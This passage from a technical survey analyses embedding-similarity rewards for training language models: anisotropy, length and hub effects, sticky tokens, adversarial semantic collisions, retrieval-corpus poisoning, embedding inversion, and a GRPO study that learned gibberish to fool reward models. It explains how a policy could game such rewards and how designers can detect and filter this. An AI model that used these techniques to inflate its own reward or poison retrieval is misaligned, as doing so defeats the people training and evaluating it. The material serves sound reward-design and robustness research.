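Whether a policy can get near the high-scoring vectors found by algebra depends on where encoders place real texts. Researchers have measured this in three kinds of model, and a finding for one kind often doesn't hold for another. Static word vectors, such as Word2Vec and GloVe, give each word one fixed vector. Raw language-model states are the internal vectors of a model such as BERT or GPT-2 that hasn't been trained to compare texts. Sentence encoders, such as EmbeddingGemma, have been trained to compare texts, usually with a contrastive objective. Most embedding rewards use a sentence encoder, though BERTScore uses raw states.

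### How crowded the vectors are

The usual measure of anisotropy is the average cosine between randomly paired texts. *Rethinking Pivot Programming Languages in Code Language Models* (2026) adds a second measure, the norm of the average vector divided by the average norm:

$$\frac{\big\|\frac1M\sum_i f(y_i)\big\|}{\frac1M\sum_i\|f(y_i)\|}.$$

Both are near 0 when the vectors spread evenly and near 1 when they all share a direction. For vectors of length one, the ratio equals $\|\mu\|$, which is also the average score of a contentless text whose embedding points in the mean direction. The random-pair cosine for these vectors is $\|\mu\|^2$ in a large sample.

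The early results concerned individual words. Jun Gao and co-authors (2019) found that the word vectors of text-generating models crowd into a narrow cone, which they called the representation degeneration problem. In *How Contextual are Contextualized Word Representations?*, Ethayarajh (2019) compared randomly sampled words in every layer of BERT, GPT-2 and an older model, ELMo. The average cosine was above zero in every layer except ELMo's input layer, which ignores context. In GPT-2 it was about 0.6 in the middle layers and almost 1 in the last. Static vectors, which also ignore context, are much less crowded. In *All Bark and No Bite*, Timkey and van Schijndel (2021) measured average cosines of 0.10 and 0.13 for the two static sets they tested, against 0.98 in one layer of the language model XLNet.

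Random sentence pairs also have high cosines in newer raw models. *MoganBert-TR* (2026) reports averages between 0.78 and 0.98 for four Turkish models. Contrastive training usually lowers the average cosine, but by very different amounts. The table shows six of the nineteen encoders that Parupudi (2026) compared in *Anisotropy Decides Cosine vs. Rank Metrics for Text Embeddings*. The last column is the square root of the random-pair cosine.

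| Encoder | Kind | Random-pair cosine | Largest dimension's share of variance | Average score at the mean direction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 | raw | 0.996 | 41% | 0.998 |
| RoBERTa-base | raw | 0.954 | 8.4% | 0.98 |
| BERT-base | raw | 0.549 | 1.5% | 0.74 |
| E5-large | contrastive | 0.696 | 0.2% | 0.83 |
| BGE-base | contrastive | 0.316 | 0.3% | 0.56 |
| all-mpnet-base | contrastive | 0.016 | 0.3% | 0.13 |

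*Correcting Mean Bias in Text Embeddings* (Ren, Sun and Liang, 2025) directly measured the length of the mean embedding, $\|\mu\|$, for 38 sentence encoders on Wikipedia sentences. It ranged from 0.19 for all-MiniLM-L6-v2 to 0.86 for e5-small, with sentence-t5-base at 0.84. Twenty of the 38 were above 0.75, but Ren and colleagues had deliberately added encoders with long mean vectors, so that share overstates how common such encoders are.

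The average cosine also depends on the texts. Liu and Shu (2026), in *Embedding Cosine Measures Text Length Before It Measures Homogenization*, found an average of 0.11 for all-mpnet-base on comments from two political forums on Reddit, and 0.02 on answers from Stack Exchange. For BGE-base the averages were 0.52 and 0.48, well above Parupudi's 0.32. Designers therefore have to measure the baseline on outputs from their own task.

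A raw cosine is also hard to interpret because its scale depends on the encoder. Tacheny (2026), in *What Does a Cosine of 0.8 Mean?*, ran six sentence encoders on the same 1,379 pairs of sentences with human similarity ratings. The encoders ranked the pairs about equally well, with rank correlations between 0.81 and 0.86. However, 17.5% of the pairs had a cosine of at least 0.8 with all-mpnet-base, compared with 84.5% with gte-base. People rated 24.5% of the pairs that similar. A reward that is zero below a cosine of 0.8 would be strict with the first encoder, but with the second it would reward almost any text on a related subject.

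Tacheny corrects each encoder's cosines by fitting an increasing function that converts them to the scale of human ratings. On new pairs, the average gap between converted scores and human ratings was below 0.04 for every encoder. The conversion makes a threshold meaningful, but it can't stop a policy from exploiting the encoder, because an increasing function never changes which of two outputs scores higher against a given reference.

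### A few dimensions, and why they arise

Cosine similarity is a sum with one term per dimension, so Timkey and van Schijndel could calculate how much each dimension contributes to the average similarity. In one layer of XLNet, a single dimension out of 768 contributed more than 99% of it. They call such dimensions rogue dimensions.

A dimension with a large but constant value can raise every cosine without affecting comparisons. To check for this, Timkey and van Schijndel removed the top dimensions and recalculated the similarities. After they removed one dimension from BERT's second-to-last layer, the new similarities explained less than 5% of the variation in the old ones. For the static vectors, the figure stayed at 93% or more even after they removed five dimensions.

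The rogue dimensions responded strongly to full stops and to the first position in the text. If a cosine reward is computed from such states, a policy might earn a higher reward by matching the reference's punctuation while getting the content wrong. Scaling the vectors to length one wouldn't help, since cosine similarity already does that.

Sentence encoders mostly lack rogue dimensions. In nine of the ten contrastive encoders Parupudi tested, no dimension held more than 0.5% of the variance. In the tenth, E5-Mistral, the largest share was 2.6%. E5-large has a high cosine between random pairs even though its variance is well spread, because its vectors share a large, nearly constant component and differ from one another in many directions.

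*Rare Tokens Degenerate All Tokens* (2021) gives one of the two main explanations for anisotropy in language models, attributing it to the training of rare tokens. Training raises the score of the correct next token and lowers the scores of the others. Rare tokens are hardly ever correct, so training keeps pushing their vectors away from the contexts of common tokens, and the remaining vectors then degenerate too. Freezing the rare tokens' vectors during training reduced the problem for the whole vocabulary.

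Godey, de la Clergerie and Sagot (2024), in *Anisotropy Is Inherent to Self-Attention in Transformers*, argue that the architecture causes anisotropy. They found it in language models whose training objectives should avoid the rare-token effect, and in transformers for other kinds of data. *Is Anisotropy Inherent to Transformers?* (2023) found it in character-level models. It also examined untrained layers, but acknowledges that these can't show what training adds. Rare tokens therefore can't explain all anisotropy. The two explanations are still compatible, because the rare-token effect concerns the vocabulary's vectors and the architectural explanation concerns the states that a transformer computes from them.

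The contrastive loss may also explain why a sentence encoder's cosines can all fall in a narrow band near the top of the scale. Tacheny points out that E5 was trained with a temperature $\tau$ of 0.01. At that temperature, raising a passage's cosine by 0.05 multiplies its weight in the loss by $e^5$, or about 150, so the encoder can reach a low loss without spreading its cosines further apart.

### Whether anisotropy does any harm

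Parupudi's results suggest that concentrated variance makes cosine similarity less accurate, while a shared component mostly doesn't. The largest dimension held more than 1% of the variance in nine of the nineteen encoders. Cosine similarity had an average rank correlation of 0.32 with human judgements on these nine, against 0.60 on the other ten. Switching to a measure that compares the rank order of the dimensions, and so ignores how large the largest one is, raised the correlation by 0.05 on the first group and gave no gain on the second. An encoder's gain from switching had a linear correlation of 0.95 with the largest dimension's share of the variance, and 0.69 with the random-pair cosine.

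Gao and colleagues instead argue that anisotropy damages search only when it comes from mixing different content in one text. To test this, they lengthened each sentence in a corpus by repeating it, by adding the sentences that followed it, or by adding random sentences. They then used each original sentence to search for its lengthened version. With repetition, the nearest text was almost always the right one, even at ten copies. With one added sentence, the nearest text was right about 70% of the time, and less often with more. The test somewhat exaggerates the damage, because a text with nine extra sentences is also about other things.

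Neither result shows that a reward is safe. The ordinary texts in search and similarity benchmarks all have roughly the same share of the common component, so that component has little effect on their ranking, but a policy can write text with a larger share. E5-large can therefore do well on benchmarks even though a text with no content, embedded at the model's mean direction, would average 0.83.

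This property shows most directly in a similarity reward with a varying reference, where a policy would gain by writing bland text on roughly the right subject. A novelty reward instead favors odd answers, because ordinary ones all start with a high similarity to the memory. Scaling the embeddings to length one removes neither incentive.

### Centring, removing directions and whitening

If a shared component or a few dominant directions cause the problem, a designer can try to remove them after encoding. All the common methods use a sample of texts to estimate what to remove. Centring subtracts the sample's mean embedding $\mu$ from an embedding $e$. Projection removes only the part of $e$ along the mean direction $\hat\mu$, leaving $e-(\hat\mu\cdot e)\,\hat\mu$. In both cases, the designer usually then scales the result to length one.

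The all-but-the-top method subtracts the mean and removes the top principal components, the directions in which the centred vectors vary most. Whitening subtracts the mean and divides each principal component by its standard deviation, so the vectors vary equally in every direction. Standardising subtracts the mean and divides each original dimension by its standard deviation.

These methods improve similarity measurements on raw language-model states. Timkey and van Schijndel compared similarities between words with human ratings and found that standardising improved the agreement in almost every layer of four models. Centring alone also helped in most cases, but not in the last layers of GPT-2 and XLNet, where the rogue dimensions have high variance as well as large means. On Parupudi's nine crowded encoders, removing the top ten components raised the average rank correlation from 0.32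 to 0.42. Removing ten random directions made almost no difference.

Sentence encoders have much less to gain. In Parupudi's well-spread group, removing the top ten components lowered the correlation by 0.014, because those directions carry meaning. Ren and colleagues tested projection on hundreds of tasks and found that it reliably improved classification for 29 of 38 encoders and reliably worsened it for none. In a closer comparison of five encoders, the average gain over all tasks was at most 0.7 percentage points. Results on search tasks were more mixed, and sentence-t5-base got reliably worse.

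Whitening did worst, lowering the scores of all five of Ren and colleagues' encoders by 0.6 to 5.2 points. Su and co-authors had proposed it in 2021 to repair BERT's raw sentence vectors. Whitening stretches directions with little variance until they count as much as those with high variance. In a trained encoder, many of these low-variance directions may hold mostly noise.

Benchmarks can't show whether a correction would stop a policy from exploiting the encoder. Centring removes the reward for a contentless text, but rescaling the centred vectors to length one magnifies small differences between texts near the mean, because their centred vectors are short. In an experiment by Doshi and Hauser, writers who had seen a story idea from an AI wrote stories that were more alike than those of unaided writers. Liu and Shu found this effect with the raw embeddings of three encoders, but after centring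 and rescaling, the AI-assisted stories appeared less alike than the unaided ones in all three. The AI-assisted stories were closer to the mean, so their centred vectors were shorter and rescaling magnified them more.

In training, a centred reward would give bland outputs unpredictable scores, and GRPO would turn those into full-sized advantages. This is still better than reliably rewarding blandness. An alternative is to centre both vectors without rescaling them, but then the length of the centred output vector affects the reward.

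Corrections also depend on a good estimate of the mean. For one multilingual encoder, Ren and colleagues found that the mean direction for English had a cosine of 0.97 with the mean direction for ten languages. Putting a classification instruction in front of each text turned the mean direction by 30 degrees. Projecting out the direction measured without the instruction from embeddings made with it, or the reverse, would leave half of the shared component ($\sin 30°=0.5$), so a designer should estimate the mean with the same instruction and the same kind of text as in training.

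### Norm and word frequency

In static word vectors, the norm partly reflects how specific a word is. Schakel and Wilson found in 2015 that, among words of equal frequency, those that appear in consistent contexts have longer vectors. *Norm of Word Embedding Encodes Information Gain*, by Oyama and co-authors, links a word's squared norm to how much its typical neighbours differ from the language's overall mix of words. The word "the" appears next to almost anything, so its vector is short.

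Norm can rise or fall with word frequency. In Word2Vec, it first rises and then falls. Very rare words have short vectors because training starts them near zero and seldom updates them. Li and co-authors (2020) found that rare words in BERT's vocabulary have longer vectors than frequent ones. These findings concern single words and may not hold for sentence encoders, which add pooling and further training.

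Most sentence encoders normalize their output vectors, which discards the norm. Ren and colleagues checked 29 encoders and found that 28 produce vectors of length one. With any of those 28, a reward equal to the norm would be the same for every output, so a policy would learn nothing from it, and a dot product would equal the cosine. The norm matters only if the designer picks an encoder that doesn't normalize or takes the vector from before normalization.

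Feng and Watanabe (2026), in *When Does Embedding Magnitude Matter?*, point out that the norm of a search query multiplies every document's dot product equally, so of the two norms, only the document's can change the ranking. In a dot-product reward, the reference corresponds to the query and the output to the document. Scaling the reference to unit norm therefore doesn't stop a policy from raising its reward by increasing the output's norm, while scaling the output to unit norm stops it from gaining directly in this way.

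Normalising the output can discard useful information, however. Feng and Watanabe trained the search encoder Contriever without constraining the document's norm. Its search score was 33.4 when the evaluation used the norm and 27.3 when it didn't, which suggests that the encoder had learned to give relevant documents longer vectors. An encoder they trained from a Qwen3 language model failed to learn this even with 503,000 examples, and using its norms made the results worse. Parupudi compared nineteen measures on sentence similarity, and the raw dot product did worst. A designer therefore probably loses little by normalising the output when the reward is meant to measure similarity.

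A policy rewarded with an unnormalised dot product could raise its reward by choosing words with long vectors. In an encoder that averages static vectors, these would be specific, fairly uncommon words, so the text might fill up with jargon. Normalising the output doesn't fully prevent this, because words with long vectors still dominate the average that sets the embedding's direction.

Word frequency also affects cosine similarity. In 2022 Kaitlyn Zhou and co-authors showed that cosines between BERT's vectors underestimate how similar people judge very frequent words to be. One reason may be that the vectors for words such as "the", "of" and "to" change a lot from one context to another, even though the words' meanings hardly change. Ethayarajh found that these vectors were among those that changed most in the three models he studied.

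This matters most for rewards that compare individual tokens, such as BERTScore. Precision averages over the output's tokens, and a common word in a new context may match the reference poorly even when it is correct. A policy might therefore raise its precision by dropping function words and keeping distinctive terms, which would make its prose less fluent. The recall half of the score limits the gain because it also counts the reference's common words. Normalising doesn't help, since BERTScore already scales every token vector to length one.

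### Length

Embeddings of long texts tend to be more similar to each other than embeddings of short texts. Liu and Shu cut 20,000 Reddit comments to their first 10, 20, 40, 80 and 150 words, so the authors and topics were the same at every length. Between 10 and 150 words, the average cosine between embeddings rose from 0.90 to 0.97 with DeBERTa, a raw language model, and from 0.45 to 0.61 with BGE. With all-mpnet-base it stayed between 0.13 and 0.15. Closeness to the mean direction also correlated with the logarithm of comment length, at 0.52 for DeBERTa and 0.60 for BGE.

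In that experiment both texts in a pair got longer, but a policy controls only its own output. Suppose that short and long comments share one mean direction and are otherwise unrelated. With BGE, a 10-word output would then have an average similarity of $\sqrt{0.45\times0.61}\approx0.52$ to unrelated 150-word references, and a 150-word output would average 0.61. The policy's reward would therefore rise by 0.09 just from writing longer outputs.

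The assumption of a single mean direction is only approximately right. After Liu and Shu centred the DeBERTa embeddings, the average cosine was 0.34 among 10-word comments, 0.03 among 40-word comments and 0.32 among 150-word comments. Very short and very long comments each cluster in a separate region. A policy could therefore also raise its reward by matching the usual length of the references, and centring would not remove that gain.

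The effect of length can even change sign. On Stack Exchange answers, BGE's average cosine hardly changed with length, and all-mpnet-base's fell over the first 40 words. A designer can't predict from an encoder's name whether a reward based on it will favour long outputs.

Liu and Shu devised an easy test for studies of whether people have written more alike since ChatGPT. They replaced every text with a random one of about the same length and repeated the analysis. In one study, by Liu himself, this reproduced 81% of the reported difference between two political groups, although the substitute texts had nothing to do with those groups. On the Stack Exchange site Super User, average length grew from 103 to 109 words while similarity appeared to rise, and the random texts fully reproduced that rise. The same substitution would work on a training run. If the reward still rises when unrelated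 texts of equal length replace the policy's outputs, length accounts for part of the rise.

One explanation for the crowding is that self-attention averages token vectors, which may smooth away more of the differences between them as a text grows. Gao and colleagues instead attribute it to the variety of content in long texts. When they lengthened sentences from scientific papers, adding random sentences brought the embeddings together about three times as much as repeating the same sentence did. That fits Liu and Shu's result, since a comment's next hundred words usually add new content.

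When a sentence was repeated ten times, the transformer's embedding of the repeated text was still almost always the nearest to that of the original. The two embeddings are not exactly equal, as they would be if each were an average of fixed word vectors, but a similarity reward built on such an encoder would hardly penalise a policy that writes its answer ten times.

Thakur and colleagues, who built the search benchmark BEIR, reported in 2021 that encoders trained with a dot product tend to retrieve longer documents and those trained with cosine similarity shorter ones. A longer text can have a longer vector, which can raise its dot product with the query but not its cosine similarity. But Fayyaz, Modarressi and colleagues (2025) found in *Collapse of Dense Retrievers* that Dragon+ and Contriever favour shorter documents, although both use dot products. They built controlled comparisons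 from a dataset of facts in documents, and also found that these encoders favour documents where the matching content appears near the beginning and uses the same words as the query.

If a reward encoder has the same biases, a policy could raise its reward by putting the likely key phrase first, copying the prompt's wording where the reference probably repeats it, and stopping early. Normalising the encoder's output removes only the part of a length effect that comes from the norm. The preferences for early and literal content would remain, because they affect the vector's direction.

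### Hubs

To find hubs, *Hubness Reduction Improves Sentence-BERT Semantic Spaces* (2023) counts, for each text $x$, the number $N_k(x)$ of texts that have $x$ among their $k$ nearest neighbours, usually with $k=10$. The average count is always $k$, so hubs show up as a lopsided distribution, with a few very high counts and many low ones. The standard measure of this is the skewness of the counts, which is zero for a symmetric distribution.

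Hubs arise in high-dimensional data even when the encoder has no fault. The points closest to the centre are relatively close to all the others, so they appear in many lists of neighbours. In simulated data from a normal distribution, the same study found a skewness of up to 11.6. Scaling every vector to length one, which puts all points at the same distance from the centre, reduced the highest skewness to 0.37.

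Real embeddings still cluster around the mean direction after scaling, and the texts nearest to it can act as the centre. *Are we describing the same sound?* (2024) looked for hubs among the terms that musicians use to describe piano performances. Several of the four encoders had a skewness above 1, while BGE's was much lower. Correcting for hubs improved search results by about 20% for lists of around eight neighbours but made shorter lists worse. A few hundred musical terms are a narrow test, and hubs could be much more or less common among long answers.

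Some hubs are legitimate. *Prediction hubs are context-informed frequent tokens in LLMs* (2025) found that the tokens language models place close to many contexts are common tokens that suit those contexts. A short, widely applicable sentence may likewise be close to many references because it fits them.

A policy could use a hub to score fairly well on many prompts with one text. A similarity reward makes this possible, and the policy would then give the same answer to different questions. A novelty reward with a memory of similar texts would discourage it, since a hub is likely to be close to something already stored. But a high neighbour count alone earns the policy nothing. It means that a text is closer to many references than most of a corpus is, whereas GRPO compares the text with other answers to the same prompt, and a relevant answer will often be closer to the reference.

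## Deliberate searches for text that distorts similarity

Researchers have also searched for text that an encoder misjudges. Some of these searches indicate roughly how much such text differs from ordinary language.

### Sticky tokens

Repeating a single token in a text can distort its similarity to other texts. After contestants reported that the word "lucrarea" raised similarities in the encoder Sentence-T5, Chen, Wang and colleagues (*Sticking to the Mean*, 2025) took pairs of Wikipedia sentences with a wide range of similarities and added increasing numbers of copies of a token to one sentence in each pair. Copies of "and" made little difference, but copies of "lucrarea" pulled the similarities towards about 0.8, which is also the average similarity between tokens in the encoder's vocabulary when each is encoded separately.

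Call that average $u$. Chen and colleagues define a token $t$ as sticky if, for all sentences $s_1$ and $s_2$,

$$\big|\cos\big(f(s_1),\,f(s_2+n\text{ copies of }t)\big)-u\big|\le\epsilon,$$

whether the copies go at the start, at the end or in random positions. They set the tolerance $\epsilon$ separately for each encoder.

Because the token pulls similarity towards a fixed value, it can lower a similarity as well as raise it. If the pull to 0.8 were complete, an answer with a cosine of 0.72 would gain 0.08 and an answer with 0.90 would lose 0.10. A sticky token therefore raises a policy's reward only when its answers would otherwise score below $u$, which varies a lot between encoders. Chen and colleagues measured 0.83 for e5-small, 0.53 for BGE-base and 0.19 for all-mpnet-base. With all-mpnet-base, a sticky token would lower the score of almost any answer on the right topic.

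Testing every token on every pair would take too long, so their detector works in four steps:

1. It keeps only sentence pairs with a similarity below $u$.
2. It drops vocabulary entries that don't decode to valid text or that the tokenizer never produces from text.
3. It inserts eight copies of each remaining token into five sampled pairs and computes a score, which is high if the similarity rises often and by a lot, and lower if the token on its own already resembles the sentence. The top 2% of tokens go through.
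4. It checks these against the definition on all the pairs from the first step.

Because of the first step, the detector confirms only the upward pull. The downward pull follows from the definition and appears in the plot for "lucrarea", but Chen and colleagues didn't check it for every token.

A search of 40 encoders found 868 sticky tokens, with between 2 and 103 in each encoder. Larger encoders did not consistently have fewer. Sixty-four were special tokens, such as end-of-text and padding markers, and 191 contained characters from outside the English alphabet, often fragments of foreign words. Several encoders also had sticky placeholder tokens that were never used in pretraining. This suggests that too little training on a token can make it sticky, but that can't be the whole explanation, because some ordinary words were sticky too, such as "carpet" and "heating" in e5-base and "velvet"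 in a large Sentence-T5 model.

Chen and colleagues measured the damage by inserting sticky or ordinary tokens into benchmark texts. On NFCorpus, a medical dataset, Sentence-T5-base's search score fell from 28.6 to 13.7 with sticky tokens, but only to 28.5 with ordinary ones. On a dataset of scientific claims, sticky tokens lowered the same encoder's score from 45.8 to 26.8, but UAE-Large's only from 73.9 to 72.6. Across five encoders and six tasks, sticky tokens lowered scores by an average of 2.2 points more than ordinary tokens did, although in one clustering task ordinary tokens lowered them much more.

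Attention, the mechanism by which each token's vector takes in information from the others, may be part of the cause. In the middle layers of Sentence-T5-base, sticky tokens received attention weights above 0.4 from other tokens more often than ordinary tokens did. The difference between the two kinds of token grew from about the sixth layer to the twelfth and last. A token that receives this much attention could affect every other token's vector, so the pooled embedding would end up near the same point regardless of the sentence's content. In an anisotropic space, most texts have a similar cosine with any such point. Chen and colleagues offer a similar explanation but call it a conjecture.

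### Nonsense aimed at a known text

A semantic collision is a text that is unrelated to a target text but that a model scores as similar to it. In *Adversarial Semantic Collisions*, Song, Rush and Shmatikov (2020) searched for collisions using full access to the model. They represented each word as a weighted mixture of the whole vocabulary, used gradients to adjust the weights until the similarity rose, converted the mixtures back into real words, and repeated these steps. To keep the results unrelated to the target, they banned its content words and the 500 to 2,000 words that the model scored as most similar to it.

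Most of the attacked models read both texts together, which an embedding reward doesn't do. The closest was a chat model that embeds a conversation and a candidate reply separately and scores the reply by the dot product of the two embeddings. The collisions ranked first among the candidate replies 99.8% of the time. Their average score was 23.8, compared with 17.1 for the correct replies.

In a second version of the search, a language model proposed likely next words and the encoder's gradient influenced the choice among them. The results were much closer to English. One reply to a speaker who had trained as a vet and disliked it began "then not have been an animal, or a human or a soldier". These collisions still ranked first 86% of the time.

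Ben-Tov and Sharif ran a stronger search against nine search encoders. Their method, GASLITE, appends 100 tokens to a fixed toxic statement, then repeatedly uses the gradient to choose promising replacements for several of those tokens. The table shows the average cosine with a single search query for the four encoders whose scores are easiest to compare with a cosine reward.

| Encoder | Toxic statement alone | With the query pasted in | With searched tokens |
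|---|---|---|---|
| E5 | 0.69 | 0.88 | 0.97 |
| GTR-T5 | 0.40 | 0.79 | 0.96 |
| MiniLM | 0.02 | 0.62 | 0.97 |
| all-MPNet | 0.00 | 0.60 | 0.96 |

This is the same quantity as a reward for similarity to a reference text. The algebra of similarity scores didn't settle whether any real text lies near a chosen vector, but the search found strings that came very close, even with part of the text fixed. Low anisotropy didn't prevent this. MiniLM and all-MPNet place unrelated texts far apart, yet the search reached similarities as high with them as with the other models. However, the search had access to the target, and a policy normally doesn't have access to the reference.

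### One text for many targets

Attacks on search systems resemble a policy's situation more closely when the planted passage has to rank high for queries the attacker hasn't seen. In *Poisoning Retrieval Corpora by Injecting Adversarial Passages*, Zhong, Huang and colleagues (2023) started with natural 50-token passages and replaced one token at a time, using gradients to raise the average dot product with a sample of queries. They planted the altered passages among 2.7 million Wikipedia passages and measured how often at least one reached the top 20 for a new query.

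A single planted passage succeeded for 84% of queries with the encoder Contriever, 0.5% with a fine-tuned version of Contriever, and at most 1% with each of three other encoders. Planting fifty passages, each aimed at a different cluster of queries, raised the success rate to 81% for the fine-tuned Contriever and to between 19% and 34% for the other three.

Much of Contriever's weakness came from vector length. When Zhong and colleagues replaced its dot product with cosine similarity, the success rate of fifty passages fell from 99.4% to zero, though accuracy on normal searches also fell, from 56.7% to 49.8%. Normalising therefore defeats passages that rely on a long vector, but searches designed for cosine similarity can still succeed, as GASLITE did against several cosine encoders.

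Ben-Tov and Sharif mostly targeted queries about one subject, such as Harry Potter. On six of the nine encoders, adding ten passages to a corpus of 8.8 million put at least one of them in the top ten results for more than half of the unseen queries. When the queries covered all subjects, a single passage failed, and a hundred passages reached the top ten for 5% to 20% of queries on most encoders. Dot-product encoders were generally easier to attack, and among cosine encoders success rose with anisotropy, although nine encoders are too few to establish a cause. Ben-Tov and Sharif also calculated how well passages would do if their embeddings equaled the average of the queries they targeted. The real passages achieved most of that success, so text can get close to the best compromise among a topic's queries.

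This suggests that a policy would more easily learn a separate pattern for each subject than one string that works for every prompt. But a planted passage has to outrank millions of real ones, including the correct answers, while an output under GRPO only has to score higher than the other outputs in its group, so a string that never reaches the top ten could still earn a positive advantage.

Rewards that compare token by token, as BERTScore does, may be harder to exploit with short strings. Zhong and colleagues also attacked ColBERT, a search model that matches individual token vectors. Their attack succeeded on 11.5% of queries with fifty 50-token passages, and on 20.1% when they lengthened the passages to 250 tokens. Against the fine-tuned Contriever, passages longer than about 20 tokens worked no better.

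Planted passages work on new subjects but rarely on new encoders. Fifty passages that Zhong and colleagues built from general-knowledge questions succeeded on 94% of questions about finance. Their passages worked less than 0.5% of the time when moved from Contriever to its fine-tuned version, and never worked between encoder families. Song and colleagues found transfer rates of 71% to 77% between two chat models fine-tuned from the same pretrained network, but no transfer between paraphrase detectors built on different pretrained networks. Li, Eustratiadis and Kanoulas (2025), in *Reproducing HotFlip for Corpus Poisoning Attacks in Dense Retrieval*, cut the time to build a passage from four hours to 15 minutes but still found that the attack worked poorly without access to the encoder.

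A designer can check whether a policy has learned strings that exploit the reward encoder's quirks by scoring the same outputs with an encoder from another family. If it has, the gain should be much smaller under the second encoder. The check works best if the second encoder is not part of the reward, because otherwise the policy trains against both. It also misses errors that the encoders share, such as scoring generic text too highly.

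### Recovering a text from its embedding

Embedding inversion tries to recover a text from its vector. In *Text Embeddings Reveal (Almost) As Much As Text*, Morris, Kuleshov and colleagues (2023) did this without gradients, using only the vectors of texts they chose to embed. They trained one language model to guess the text and another to correct the guess, given the target vector, the guess's vector and the difference between them. After up to 50 rounds of correction, the method recovered 92% of 32-token texts exactly from their GTR-base vectors. With an OpenAI encoder, it recovered 61%, and 8% when the texts averaged 81 tokens.

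The method requires training new models for each encoder. Elaasar and Lopes (2026), in *How Much Do Modern Embeddings Reveal?*, trained them for two newer commercial encoders and allowed only five rounds. They recovered 24.5% of short instructions from OpenAI's text-embedding-3-small, 18.5% from Mistral's encoder and 11.1% from GTR-base.

Morris and colleagues found very few outputs that had a high cosine with the original but different wording. This is mildly encouraging for embedding rewards, since it suggests that a search over fluent text that pushes the cosine close to 1 tends to arrive at the reference. But they had trained their models to reproduce the original, not to find alternatives, and the GASLITE strings show that alternatives with a cosine of 0.96 exist for a GTR encoder.

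A cosine close to 1 also doesn't guarantee correct facts. In one of their examples, the original text describes a glass artist born in Ebingen on 25 August 1954. An intermediate guess changed the date to 18 August and named a different town, but its cosine with the original was still 0.99.

### Fluent text with the wrong meaning

A small change in wording can reverse a sentence's meaning while barely changing its embedding. *Text Corpora as Concept Fields* (2026) gives an example with SONAR, a multilingual encoder. Two long sentences about grant funding that differed only in the words "very well" had a cosine of 0.96. Negating one gave a cosine of 0.98. If a GRPO group contained a faithful rewording at 0.96 and a negation at 0.98, the negation would get the higher advantage. This is a single example, and the sentences' length favours the effect, since one "not" among forty words has little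 influence on the embedding.

According to *Semantic Adapter for Universal Text Embeddings* (2025), the usual notion of semantic similarity is based mainly on topic and excludes negation. An encoder can therefore score well on similarity benchmarks while giving a statement and its negation nearly the same vector.

Encoders register negation, but cosine similarity barely reflects it. *Similarity Is Not Logic* (2026) found that in CLIP-type models, putting "not" before a concept moved its text embedding by 31% of the embedding's length, in a fairly consistent direction. Ranking images by that shift alone put an image without the concept above an image with it 70% of the time. But if both embeddings have length one, a shift of 0.31 still leaves a cosine of 0.95 between "X" and "not X".

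The same may be true of who does what to whom. *A Unifying Perspective on Language Model Representations* (2026) tested frozen sentence encoders on simple sentences with a subject, a verb and an object. A small model given only the words and their roles reproduced about 97% of the variation in the embeddings, and 95% when nouns appeared in roles it hadn't seen them in. The embeddings therefore encode roles in a regular way, but roles could still account for only a small part of each vector. A designer can't infer from these figures how far the cosine drops when the subject and object swap places.

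*TokenSwap* (2025) measured how far similarity drops in CLIP-style encoders when an image changes. Pairs of images that differed only in how their parts were arranged or related had similarities between 0.90 and 0.99, while changing a man into a woman lowered the similarity to 0.32. An image generator rewarded by such an encoder would get a strong signal to include the right objects but a weak one to relate them correctly.

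Sentence order can also affect similarity when it shouldn't. *CLIP Is Shortsighted* (2026) swapped the first two sentences of detailed image captions, which moved the summary sentence to second place. Matching captions to images got worse for all four models tested, by 8.5% for SigLIP2. A policy could therefore increase its reward by putting its summary first, without changing the content.

Negations and swapped names are easier for a policy to reach than nonsense strings, because a fluent model produces them routinely. But if right and wrong versions score about the same, the reward does not push the policy toward the wrong one. The main risk is that training fails to correct errors the policy already makes.

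### Filters and adversarial training

The usual defence is to reject text with high perplexity, which means it is very improbable under a language model. GPT-2 perplexity separated Zhong and colleagues' planted passages from real ones almost perfectly. The filter fails when the search takes fluency into account. Removing 90% of Song and colleagues' unconstrained chat collisions would also discard 5% of real replies, which may be tolerable, but removing 90% of the fluent collisions would discard 94% of real replies. Ben-Tov and Sharif added GPT-2 perplexity to their objective, and their attack on E5 still kept most of its success after filtering.

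Repetition gets past such filters as well. Language models give high probability to a common word that has already occurred many times in a row, and Song and colleagues exploited this by padding collisions with runs of "to" and "a". A filter strict enough to catch 90% of these collisions in the chat data would also reject 77% of the real replies. A KL penalty depends on the same kind of probability, so it too is small when a policy repeats a common word.

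A vocabulary filter could remove special tokens and unexpected scripts before encoding. Chen and colleagues didn't test any remedy and removed invalid entries only to speed up their detector. By their counts, blocking every special token and every token with non-English characters would still leave at least 613 of the 868 sticky tokens, including ordinary words that a designer can't ban. The reward code could instead limit how often an output repeats a word, but this would also penalise some legitimate text. Banning words related to the target doesn't help, since Song and colleagues found their collisions under that restriction.

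BERTScore, a different kind of similarity measure, was better at distinguishing the nonsense from correct replies. Its average score against the chat contexts was 0.14 for the correct replies, −0.10 for the fluent collisions and −0.31 for the unconstrained ones. The searches had not optimised against BERTScore, so this supports using a separate metric as a check but doesn't show that BERTScore would stay reliable if it were the reward.

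Song and colleagues proposed adversarial training, which would add collisions to the encoder's training data as examples of unrelated text. They did not test it because finding new collisions for every training example would be very slow. Adversarial training would probably stop the known collisions from working, but a new search might find others. This possibility is important for a frozen encoder because the policy has its whole training run to find them.

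### From searching to sampling

Most of these searches used gradients to choose among thousands of tokens at each position, which a policy can't do. In *Fooling Reward Models with Gibberish*, Zhang, Huo and colleagues (2026) tested whether reinforcement learning can find nonsense that fools a learned reward model, using only the model's scores. Such a model reads a prompt and an answer and scores the answer's quality.

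One study trained a language model with GRPO but used a fixed random permutation of the vocabulary to replace each token before the reward model scored the text. Ordinary sentences therefore reached the reward model as gibberish. Against one leading reward model, the coded answers at first averaged −18.2, and about 1% of them beat GPT-5's answers to the same prompts, which averaged 17.5. After training, they averaged 43.8, and all 800 test answers beat GPT-5's. Strings of random tokens averaged −3.4 and never beat GPT-5's answers, so the reward model was overrating particular patterns that training had found, not gibberish in general.

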